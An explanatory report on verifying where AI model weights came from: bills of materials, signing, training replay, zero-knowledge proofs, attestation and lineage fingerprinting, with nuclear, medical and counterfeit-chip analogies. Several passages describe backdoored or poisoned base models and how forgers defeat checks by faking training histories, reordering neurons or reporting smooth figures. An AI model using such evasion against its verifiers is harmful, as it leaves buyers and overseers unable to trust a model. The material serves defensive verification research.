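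Some parts are ineligible for dedication. The eCFR's definition of a commercial-grade item for nuclear power plants excludes items that need inspections during design and manufacture to ensure that defects are found and corrected. Under the regulation, this means that "one or more critical characteristics of the item cannot be verified". A weld inside a sealed assembly might be an example, if an inspector could examine it only before the next piece went on. The plant has to obtain such a part from a supplier with a nuclear quality programme, or control its manufacture to the same standard.

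The timing matters because dedication can include checks during production. If tests after delivery can't effectively verify a characteristic, NRC inspectors expect the buyer to identify it and arrange a suitable check while the supplier is making the part. This helps only a buyer who orders before the part is made, not one who already has the finished part and finds that nobody did the check.

In a petition that led to a 1995 rule change, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, asked the NRC to widen the definition of commercial grade to cover any item that nobody had yet dedicated. The institute argued that the existing rules discouraged vendors from maintaining nuclear quality programmes, and that the change would improve prices and delivery times without harming safety. All but one of the 23 public comments supported the petition, but the NRC granted it only in part.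 The current definition still has the exclusion for power plants, so they can't use a shortage of suppliers to justify a missing inspection.

Digital equipment is harder to dedicate because a buyer can test a program in only a small fraction of the situations it may be used in. A 1996 EPRI guide addresses this by adding dependability to the physical and performance characteristics that a buyer has to verify. The buyer assesses dependability largely from how the vendor developed the software and how it has performed in service, which again requires records. The NRC endorsed the guide in 1997. Of the six EPRI guides on digital equipment that the NRC considered in 2017, it had endorsed two and had not reviewed the other four.

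### Medical software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices often use software whose development they cannot examine. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate records of its development.

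Under the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, the manufacturer classifies software by the harm it could contribute to, from class A, where no injury is possible, to class C, where a failure could cause death or serious injury. The manufacturer must record the exact version of each SOUP component. For classes B and C, it must also specify what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs. If a failure of the component could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known faults, if there is one, for any that are relevant.

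None of this recreates the missing development records. When the manufacturer classifies the software, it assumes a 100% probability of software failure because no agreed method exists for estimating the true figure. It can then reduce the risk with safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how far a motor can turn.

For class C software, the manufacturer must also identify which components it needs to isolate from each other to control risk, and make sure the isolation works. For example, a drug pump might use a general-purpose graphics library to draw its screen. If the library runs on the same processor as the dosing software, a fault in the library could overwrite the memory that holds the dose. The manufacturer could put the dosing software on a separate processor that accepts only a few simple commands and refuses any flow rate above a fixed limit. The library might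 still crash, but it could no longer corrupt the dose in memory. It could still show a nurse the wrong number, so the manufacturer would also need a safeguard against that.

Isolation is useful because it doesn't require knowing the component's history. But the device must stay safe when the component fails, usually because something simpler can check or limit what it does. For example, a fixed limit can stop a pump from running too fast. This is much harder if the unknown software makes the main medical judgement, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, because no equally simple rule can catch a missed tumour.

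These requirements are also mainly about accidental faults. A supplier's fault list won't mention a flaw that somebody planted on purpose.

### Testing for counterfeit electronics

Buyers of electronic parts often have to consider deliberate deception. A military aircraft may need a chip that went out of production years ago, and independent brokers may be the only sellers left. Some of their stock comes from scrapped circuit boards, with the old markings sanded off and new ones printed on. For US government buyers, a used part sold as new counts as counterfeit even if it works.

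SAE AS6171, a set of test methods from the standards body SAE International, is for parts like these. The buyer first assesses the risk, based on the seller, the part and the product that will contain it. The higher the risk, the more kinds of test are used. Inspectors look for sanding marks under a microscope and apply solvents to see whether a false surface comes off. X-rays can show whether the internal structure varies within a batch. The laboratory may also open a few chips to read the manufacturer's marks on the silicon, run electrical tests or, in the most demanding cases, reconstruct the circuit design.

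Many of these tests look for traces of the fraud rather than for poor performance, since a worn chip may perform normally on the day of the test. The laboratory also can't rely on one sample the way a steel stockholder does, because a dishonest broker can mix genuine chips with fakes. The batch may therefore have no common origin even if all the labels match, so laboratories run non-destructive tests on many more chips than they open.

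Counterfeiters can adapt to the tests. When inspectors used acetone to remove false surfaces, some counterfeiters switched to coatings that acetone didn't dissolve, and laboratories had to adopt stronger solvents. If a batch passes, the laboratory found none of the signs it looked for, but the batch could still be counterfeit. Buyers who have the choice are better off buying from the original manufacturer or an authorised distributor, whose records can trace the chip back to the factory.

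## Records that can travel with model weights, and who must keep them

Records that can accompany model weights range from a page of text that anyone could have written to a mathematical proof that particular training steps took place. Stronger records are much harder to fake, but so far they cover only short stretches of a model's history.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is mostly prose, with a few structured tags. It usually has room for the model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limitations. An AI bill of materials puts similar information into fixed fields. Chang and colleagues suggest that it could record:

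- the base model, how the publisher derived the new model from it, and any merges
- the main datasets
- the models that supplied synthetic data or acted as teachers or judges
- the licences and any outside training services
- anyone who can still access or update the running model

A company with such a list for each of its models could search its records when it learned that a base model was faulty, as an airline does when it is notified of a bad batch of parts. The search would be unreliable at present because most publishers on Hugging Face leave out basic entries such as datasets and training settings.

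A stricter format could also settle what an empty base-model field means by requiring publishers who trained from scratch to write "none" and state who is making that claim. People could still lie, but a false statement gives a buyer better grounds for complaint than an omission does.

Anyone using these records also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Cisco treats two models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because a wrong accusation of copying does immediate harm, while later reviews may still catch a missed link. That rule is sensible in a licence dispute, but a certifier trying to rule out an inherited backdoor needs the opposite rule, because a model with uncertain parents could have inherited the faults of any of them.

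Even a complete list is easy to alter. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that SPDX, a popular format for software bills of materials, had no signature in version 2.3. An attacker could therefore change a file and then edit its checksum in the list to match. (C2PA is an industry coalition best known for its tamper-evident labels on photos and videos.)

### Signing the files

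Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, has released a library for signing models. Google recommends using it with Sigstore, a set of tools that programmers already use to sign software. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one.
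2. The publisher logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a signing key that expires within minutes, so the publisher has no permanent key to lose.
3. The library uses the key to sign the list of hashes.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, which anyone can search and nobody can quietly edit.
5. The user's computer recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files, then checks them against the signed list, the publisher's identity and the log.

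If everything matches, the files are the ones the publisher signed. The check would reveal whether someone had broken into a repository and altered the weights. The log also makes it hard for a publisher to give one customer a different version without leaving a trace.

None of this is evidence about what happened before the first step. A publisher could train a backdoor into a model and then sign it, and every later check would pass. Google's guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but even trustworthy infrastructure isn't enough if the publisher used poisoned data or started from a bad base model.

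Signatures don't carry over to derivative models either. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hashes, so the new publisher has to create a new signature. If Cursor had signed Composer 2 at launch, the signature would have shown Cursor's name but not that the model was built on Kimi K2.5.

Under C2PA, the publisher attaches a signed record containing the model's hash and a list of "ingredients", each with its own hash. A fine-tuned model or LoRA adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If the base model also has a signed record, the buyer can follow the chain of signatures back. C2PA also recommends recording checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that people can trace several releases to a shared ancestor.

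The hashes identify exactly which base model and dataset the publisher claims to have used, so the publisher can't substitute a cleaner dataset later. But they don't show that the publisher used either one. Someone could list the hash of a respected public dataset and train on something else. The signer can't disown the claim, but, as with forged aircraft certificates, the buyer needs evidence the seller doesn't control to know whether it is true.

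### Replaying the training

A verifier can get such evidence by repeating part of the training and checking whether it produces the same weights. Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, works this way. As *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, summarises it, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the exact batch of data, a cryptographic signature of that data, and the settings. The verifier picks a saved point, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results.

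The comparison needs some tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results even on the same kind of chip. Researchers have exploited that tolerance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two papers showing that false proofs can take little computation to produce. A forger can start with the finished model and work backwards to a plausible history. For example, they can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished ones, or construct training data that pushes the weights in the desired direction.

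*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoids the need for a tolerance by making the calculations repeat exactly. In the paper's tests, replay reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The system is for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model with a LoRA adapter. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the records before the auditor chooses which steps to replay, so the provider can't correct only the steps that will be checked.

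Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but can easily miss a single bad step. If k of N steps are bad and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance of detection is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The actual chance can be somewhat higher, because the auditor also replays the steps between the last checkpoint and the chosen one.

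Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating audits on steps with unusual changes in the model's error or unusually large updates to its weights. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, this suspicious group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps where the provider had skipped the update. On a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests. When the skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group, targeting took 38% longer than random sampling to reach the same chance of finding one. A provider who knew the system could also report smooth-looking figures to avoid attention.

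### Checking the training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pursued the harder goal of confirming that a model's weights came from a particular dataset, even if a forger was willing to use more computing power than the original training took. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier makes three kinds of check.

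The first prevents the trainer from working backwards. The trainer has to calculate a random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example changes the seed, and therefore both the starting weights and the order.

The verifier then looks for signs that the model has recently seen the data. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse:

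memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on a training example is 3.0, the memorization score is 0.2. Each batch's average score should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that batch. Fabricated checkpoints don't show this pattern. The verifier can also replay any section that looks suspicious.

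In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these checks exposed a history spliced together from two training runs, checkpoints made by blending other checkpoints, and data that the trainer claimed to have used but had left out. Secretly added data was harder to find, because the verifier can't run the memorization check on data that the trainer is hiding and has to look for a jump in the weights, then replay that section of training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions in a few places would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

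The method also excludes reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. Much of Composer 2's training would therefore be outside it.

### Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

With replay, the trainer has to show private data and weights to the verifier. Hardware attestation can avoid this. A processor with a protected area runs the training program, then uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it ran and what came out. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but says it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

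Hardware attestations can be forged. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a company attesting to its own training may well have.

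A trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show how weights were trained without relying on a trusted chip. The trainer publishes a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them, then turns the training calculation into a huge set of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less.

Producing the proof takes much longer. According to Xia and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune would take 34 to 69 hours on one data-centre GPU. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, for a model of unreported size. Proving the entire pretraining of a large base model, which updates every weight over a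 far longer run, is well beyond either system.

| Method | Cost | Largest model tried | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning and similar replay | Repeating the chosen steps | 7 billion weights for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone | Forged histories in the original scheme; bad steps that nobody samples in later ones |
| Proof-of-training-data | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any replay | 1 billion weights for the memorization check, 124 million for the tests against forgery | Small additions of data; small direct edits to the weights |
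| Hardware attestation | Little extra computing | Depends on the available chips more than the method | Statements signed with stolen keys |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times as long as the training step | 13 billion weights, adapters only | Anything outside the equations, such as how the trainer chose the data |

Attestation also can't show that the training data were harmless. If a provider declares a poisoned dataset and trains on it as agreed, the attestation will still be genuine. Somebody still has to inspect the data, which a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide.

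Derivative models have a further problem because their training starts from the base model's weights. ReplayAudit stores a hash that identifies the base model, but its designers warn that a valid hash doesn't certify the history before a checkpoint. Choi and colleagues' defence against forged histories relies partly on verifiably random starting weights, which a fine-tuned model doesn't have.

A verifier could follow the chain further back if whoever trained the base model had kept the right records. For the Pythia models, the research group EleutherAI published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data, which let Choi and colleagues run their memorization check long after training ended. Few publishers have done the same, and a publisher can't go back and set the random seed for a model it has already trained.

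### vTune and limits on fine-tuning

Some customers worry only that a provider will charge them for fine-tuning and return the base model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues designed vTune to detect this. The customer adds a few examples to the fine-tuning data, each with a trigger phrase at the end of the question and an unusual "signature" phrase at the start of the answer. After getting the model back, the customer sends it some of the triggers. A model trained on the examples should respond with the signature, and one that wasn't is very unlikely to.

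Zhang and colleagues tested vTune on seven datasets with open models of up to 13 billion weights, and on closed models including GPT-4. In the open-model tests, the added examples made up 0.5% of the data. vTune adds about 1% to the provider's work. A model passed if the signature appeared for at least 10% of the triggers tested. They put the chance of passing by luck at around 1 in 10⁴⁰, assuming that the provider guessed the most likely signature. The true chance is probably higher, because the calculation treats each match as independent, whereas all the examples appear to share a signature, so one correct guess would match them all. But the chance could be far higher than 1 in 10⁴⁰ and still be low enough.

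The test plants a harmless backdoor in the customer's own model. Passing shows that the provider trained on the planted examples, but doesn't rule out training on other data as well. The signature never appeared by accident in a check of 100 ordinary prompts, but the customer should still record the trigger, or a later owner who finds it may reasonably suspect sabotage.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose a certificate that limits how far a fine-tune has moved from its base. The publisher of a trusted base commits to its weights, meaning that it publishes a code that fixes them. The fine-tuner commits to the new weights in the same way and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the difference between the two satisfies an agreed limit. There are three kinds of limit:

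- Size: the squares of all the changes in a block of weights, added together, have a square root no greater than some number ε.
- Rank: the changes could have come from a LoRA adapter with, say, eight columns in one of its thin matrices and eight rows in the other.
- Sparsity: no more than a set number of weights have changed.

To prove the rank limit, the fine-tuner writes the changes as a polynomial and claims it equals a sum of eight simpler products. The verifier compares the two sides at one random point. If the claim is false, the chance that they still agree is less than 1 in 2²⁴³ for blocks of up to 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

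Shang and colleagues tested the system on a LoRA fine-tune of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The whole proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of changes. It took about six minutes to produce and about a hundredth of a second to check. These times are only a rough guide, because the prototype simulated some of the cryptography. The verifier rejected all 500 attempts to pass off a rank-16 change as rank 8.

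To show that the changes are within the size limit, the fine-tuner multiplies each one by a random +1 or −1, adds up the results and proves that the total is within a set cut-off, without revealing the total or the changes. The fine-tuner does this 40 times with different random signs, and the verifier accepts the model only if all 40 proofs are valid. With the paper's settings, the published formula gives a cut-off of about 4.4ε. If the fine-tuner exceeds the limit by half, spreading the change evenly over the block, each total has a standard deviation of 1.5ε and only about 0.3% of totals exceed the cut-off. The chance that at least one of the 40 totals does so, exposing the violation, is about 13%. Shang and colleagues report catching 498 out of 500 such attempts, so the prototype may have used a stricter cut-off than the formula gives. Somebody should resolve this discrepancy before relying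 on this part of the certificate.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid certificate doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a small change to the weights can still be harmful. Choi and colleagues mention small edits to the weights as a possible way to insert a backdoor.

Neither vTune nor the certificate helps if the base model is untrustworthy. Suppose a base model contains a backdoor, and an honest provider fine-tunes it on a customer's medical records. The new model passes vTune because the provider did the fine-tuning, and it gets its certificate because the changes are small and of the agreed kind. The backdoor may still be there, and neither test checks for it. A tight limit on changes could even be a bad sign in this case, since it guarantees that the new model is close to the untrustworthy base.

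The certificate is most useful when somebody has already examined the base model thoroughly. It could then save a certifier some of the work of examining each derivative from scratch, but the certifier would still have to test how the derivative behaves.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

Most publishers will keep better records only if customers or governments insist on them. As Chang and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to developers who build on those models. Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the documentation must cover the model's design, size, licence and acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly have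 given companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and would have left this duty in place.

Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. Many of the base models that people reuse are therefore exempt from the duty that would help their users most.

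Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for compute used in the modification at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

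Composer 2 would be well above the threshold. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, as a Cursor employee said, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base. A LoRA fine-tune usually uses far less than one-third of the base model's compute, so its publisher takes on none of these duties. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the modification, and the law doesn't require anyone to reconstruct a base model's missing history.

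Compute is a convenient measure because companies already track it, but it is a poor indicator of risk. A short fine-tune can add a backdoor or remove a safeguard using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute.

In the United States, California's AB 2013 is probably the most relevant state law for fine-tuners. Since January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and the use of personal information and synthetic data. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, and it lists fine-tuning as an example. But the requirement applies to the data that the developer used, so a fine-tuner could argue that the base model's data are someone else's responsibility. The summary doesn't have to name the base model.

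### The House report on Chinese models

Two US House committees want to go further for models from China. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

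The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, these include:

- building up American open-weight models
- setting a standard for establishing where models come from
- creating an AI bill of materials
- barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
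- evaluating Chinese models systematically

The bill of materials would be useful whatever one thinks of the ban, because a company can't remove a faulty model it doesn't know it is running. The ban's reach depends heavily on what "Chinese-developed" means. If the term refers to the publisher's nationality, the ban will miss models that an American company built on Chinese weights. Of the 46 NVIDIA Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues classified by ancestry, 27 descend from Alibaba's Qwen, 10 from NVIDIA's own weights and 9 from Meta's Llama. A rule based on the publisher would allow all 46, but a rule based on ancestry would exclude the 27 built on Qwen.

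A rule based on nationality can also be too broad, because it would cover Chinese models that a company runs on its own servers, out of the publisher's reach. Chang and colleagues made this argument in August 2026, before the House report appeared. They accept that governments may have other reasons to use nationality, such as sanctions or industrial policy. Cisco and VAIL both have tools for comparing models, so they could benefit from rules based on ancestry, but the Nemotron figures come from NVIDIA's public documentation.

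The chairmen worry about renamed and adapted models because of their ancestry, so a rule on ancestry would address that concern better, though it would be harder to enforce. A publisher who leaves out a Qwen base today may simply be careless. If naming it meant losing federal customers, some publishers would have a strong reason to hide it, and a bill of materials they filled in themselves would be least reliable for the models the rule targeted. An agency enforcing the rule would need a way to check the claimed parent against the weights.

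## Testing which model another was built from

To check whether one model was built from another, a tester first assumes that the two were trained independently, which is called the null hypothesis. The tester then measures how similar the models are and calculates how often independently trained models would be at least that similar. This proportion is the p-value. A tester who declares a link only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly link about one in a thousand independent pairs, so the threshold sets the false positive rate.

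A similarity score doesn't come with an error rate. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a popular measure that compares, on a scale from 0 to 1, the numbers two models compute internally while processing the same texts. It gave 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers about as large as a typical test would use. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but seven real models that didn't descend from one another still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. One small Qwen model scored higher against a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

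A p-value can also mislead if the tester misjudges how similar independent models can be. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using two Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them in separate runs, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The pair scored 0.80 on a measure of how often two models predict the same next word. A fine-tune of the first model scored 0.77 against it, and ten models from other developers scored between 0.49 and 0.65. If those ten are taken to represent independent models, the p-value for the Pythia pair is about 0.00001, which would wrongly suggest that one was derived from the other. The ten were a poor comparison group because none had trained on nearly the same data as the Pythia pair.

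The tester also has to allow for the number of candidates. Comparing one model with 1,000 possible parents at a false positive rate of 1% will produce about ten false matches. A high p-value doesn't prove independence, since the test may be too weak to detect a real link.

### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a tester with both weight files can compare them position by position. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a direct comparison of this kind averaged 0.91 for related models and 0.03 for unrelated ones.

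A tester can get a p-value from such a comparison by shuffling neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a model. Neurons have no natural order, so if two developers trained their models independently from random starting weights, neuron 5 in one model should resemble the other model's neuron 5 no more than its neuron 9. The tester scores how well the two models' neurons match in their original order, then shuffles one model's neurons 999 times and scores the match after each shuffle. If the original order scores higher than all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

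Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons and move the connections to match. The model gives the same outputs as before without retraining, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in two models, the score from directly comparing each model with its own reordered copy fell to 0.09 and 0.04.

Some fingerprints avoid this problem by combining weights so that the reordering cancels out. For example, the part of a model that decides which earlier words to attend to uses two blocks of weights, Q and K. Reordering multiplies both by the same shuffling matrix P, but their product stays the same:

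(QP)(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

The last step works because a shuffle followed by its reverse changes nothing. A fingerprint called ICS, which uses products of this kind, stayed at 1.00 after every reordering Tang and colleagues tried.

Their own method, TrFP, measures how a model's layers process a text. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each layer, TrFP records the size of the update relative to the state, how much that ratio has changed since the previous layer, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. If a layer changes the state from (3, 4) to (3, 7), the update has length 3 and the original state has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6. Swapping the two numbers in both states gives the same ratio. The tester repeats this for 200 texts, subtracts the average at each layer to leave only the differences between texts, and compares the two models' results.

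Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on 56 models from seven families, and counted two models as related if their TrFP score was at least 0.5. TrFP classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. Even if the 672 pairs were independent, a true rate of 0.4% could have produced no errors, and the pairs aren't independent because the same models appear in many of them.

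The 98 related pairs also include siblings and pairs in which the supposed parent is really the child. TrFP can therefore show that two models are related but not which came first. A tester would have to determine the order from release dates or other records.

### Comparing the answers

If a company offers a model only through its own product, outsiders have to work from its outputs. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the model's mistakes. Capable models tend to give the same right answers whatever their ancestry, so a shared wrong answer is better evidence. The name comes from stemmatics, the study of how manuscripts descend from one another, which relies on variants that scribes copied from earlier versions. The test has five steps:

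1. The tester gives the claimed parent 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, asking each one four times with the options in different positions.
2. The tester keeps the questions on which the parent mostly chooses the same wrong answer, whatever its position, and prefers it clearly to the alternatives.
3. The tester drops any question on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake.
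4. The tester ranks the remaining questions and keeps the best 40.
5. The tester puts these to the suspect model, again in four versions, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's.

The tester needs the parent's internal scores for each option but only the suspect's written answers. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of a Qwen model agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated Qwen model agreed on 10, the average for random guessing among four options.

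Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including merged and quantized ones. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs, and the best of four earlier methods found 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because, in many comparisons, the parent received plain text and the suspect received prompts in a chat format. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best earlier method found 81.6%.

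Stemma also worked well despite changes to how a company runs a model, such as a new system prompt, a role-playing instruction or added search results. Across 1,260 pairs that included such changes, it found 93.5% of the related ones at the same 1% false positive rate. That rate is approximate because it amounts to only six or seven of the 672 unrelated pairs in the main test.

A test like this might have helped outsiders investigate Composer 2, but the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Composer 2's size.

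### Using the parent's training order

The most rigorous p-values come from a test that uses the order in which the parent read its training data. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the older text. Training leaves similar traces in a language model. As in Choi and colleagues' memorization check, the model does slightly better on what it read recently, and a derivative inherits this pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for it as follows:

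1. The tester takes a random sample of passages from the parent's training data and notes when the parent read each one.
2. The tester measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage.
3. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the tester adjusts each figure using a reference model known to be independent of the parent.
4. The tester ranks the passages by position in training and by adjusted probability, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
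5. The tester works out how often a random order would give a correlation at least that high.

Suppose there are only five passages:

| Passage | Position in the parent's training | Rank by suspect's adjusted probability (5 = highest) | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n passages, the rank correlation is:

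1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8

Five passages can appear in 120 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or about 0.07, which is weak evidence despite the high correlation.

Real tests instead have tiny correlations and huge samples. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia models (a token is a word or part of one) and a million passages for most OLMo models, another family with public training data. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of 0.03 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, but a correlation of 0.001 gives about 0.4, so detecting it would require a much larger sample.

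This p-value doesn't depend on a comparison group because developers usually shuffle their training data at random. If the suspect is independent of the parent's training, every order was equally likely, even if the suspect trained on the same passages in a different order. The test correctly distinguished the two Pythia models that the output comparison had wrongly linked. Their p-values were around 10⁻²³ against their own training orders, but 0.15 and 0.96 against each other's.

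Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public fine-tunes of Pythia models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of them. All 12 OLMo models they tested had p-values below 10⁻⁴. They also found an apparent labelling error for a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. According to its documentation, EleutherAI trained it on the collection without duplicates, but the p-value was 0.91 against that training order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order for the original collection.

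A tester can run the test through a paid interface that returns only text by using the suspect model's predicted next word as a rough guide to its probabilities. For one OLMo model, a single prediction for each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. For interfaces that do report probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that the test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 price of one OpenAI model.

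They also tried to identify a model using only text it had already written. One version searches the text for phrases from the training data, but it needed at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains copies of the parent model on reshuffled data and checks whether the parent assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the copies. This version needed only 320 tokens with very small models, but it stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

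The main obstacle is that few developers publish their training order. A developer can run the test privately, but then everyone else has to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The test also depends on the developer reporting the training order honestly. A developer who wanted to falsely claim that a rival's model was built from theirs could measure which passages the rival's model assigns the highest probability to, then invent a training order to match. A signed and dated record of the order, made before the rival released its model, would prevent this.

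### Merges and long chains

A simple way to look for a model's parent is to compare the model with many candidates and pick the closest. If someone fine-tuned A to make B, then fine-tuned B to make C, this method will probably identify B as C's parent and miss A. For a merged model, it will identify only one of the parents. If the real parent isn't among the candidates, it will still return one of them.

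Testing each candidate separately avoids these problems but produces too many false matches. With a 5% false positive rate and 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 92% if the tests are independent.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to identify all of a model's ancestors and include few other models. Their method, MPS, gives every model about 100,000 unfinished sentences and records the next word each one predicts. It finds the candidate that agrees most often with the model under investigation, then tests whether that agreement is too high to be chance. The test randomly swaps the candidates' results on each sentence 1,000 times and counts how often the best score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens no more than 5% of the time, MPS adds the candidate to the set of ancestors, removes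 it from the pool and repeats the process with the remaining candidates. It stops when the best remaining candidate fails the test, and if that happens in the first round, the set is empty.

MPS is designed to return a set that contains every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. This design prioritizes not missing an ancestor, as a certifier would want. Qiu and colleagues tested MPS on 455 models from Hugging Face, most with no more than 3 billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average.

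The mathematical guarantee is limited because the proof assumes that all true ancestors are equally close to the model and closer than any other candidate. Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that similarity falls with each generation, so a grandparent is usually less similar to the model than a parent is. When that happens, the proof strictly covers only the parent. The 96% result is therefore better evidence than the theorem, but only for models like the ones they tested.

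Those tests used chains of fine-tunes rather than merges, and every candidate was either an ancestor of the tested model or unrelated to it. A real pool might contain siblings, which MPS could easily mistake for ancestors. MPS also can't find an ancestor that isn't in the pool, such as a company's unreleased model.

Tang and colleagues did test a merged model, EvoLLM-JP-7B, which combines one model tuned for Japanese and two tuned for mathematics. Its TrFP scores against the three were 0.800, 0.806 and 0.810, all well above the threshold of 0.5, so the relationship was still detectable after merging. The test doesn't show that TrFP can identify which models went into a merge, because all three are fine-tunes of the same base, Mistral 7B. Another Mistral fine-tune that wasn't part of the merge might have scored just as highly, and the experiment didn't include one.

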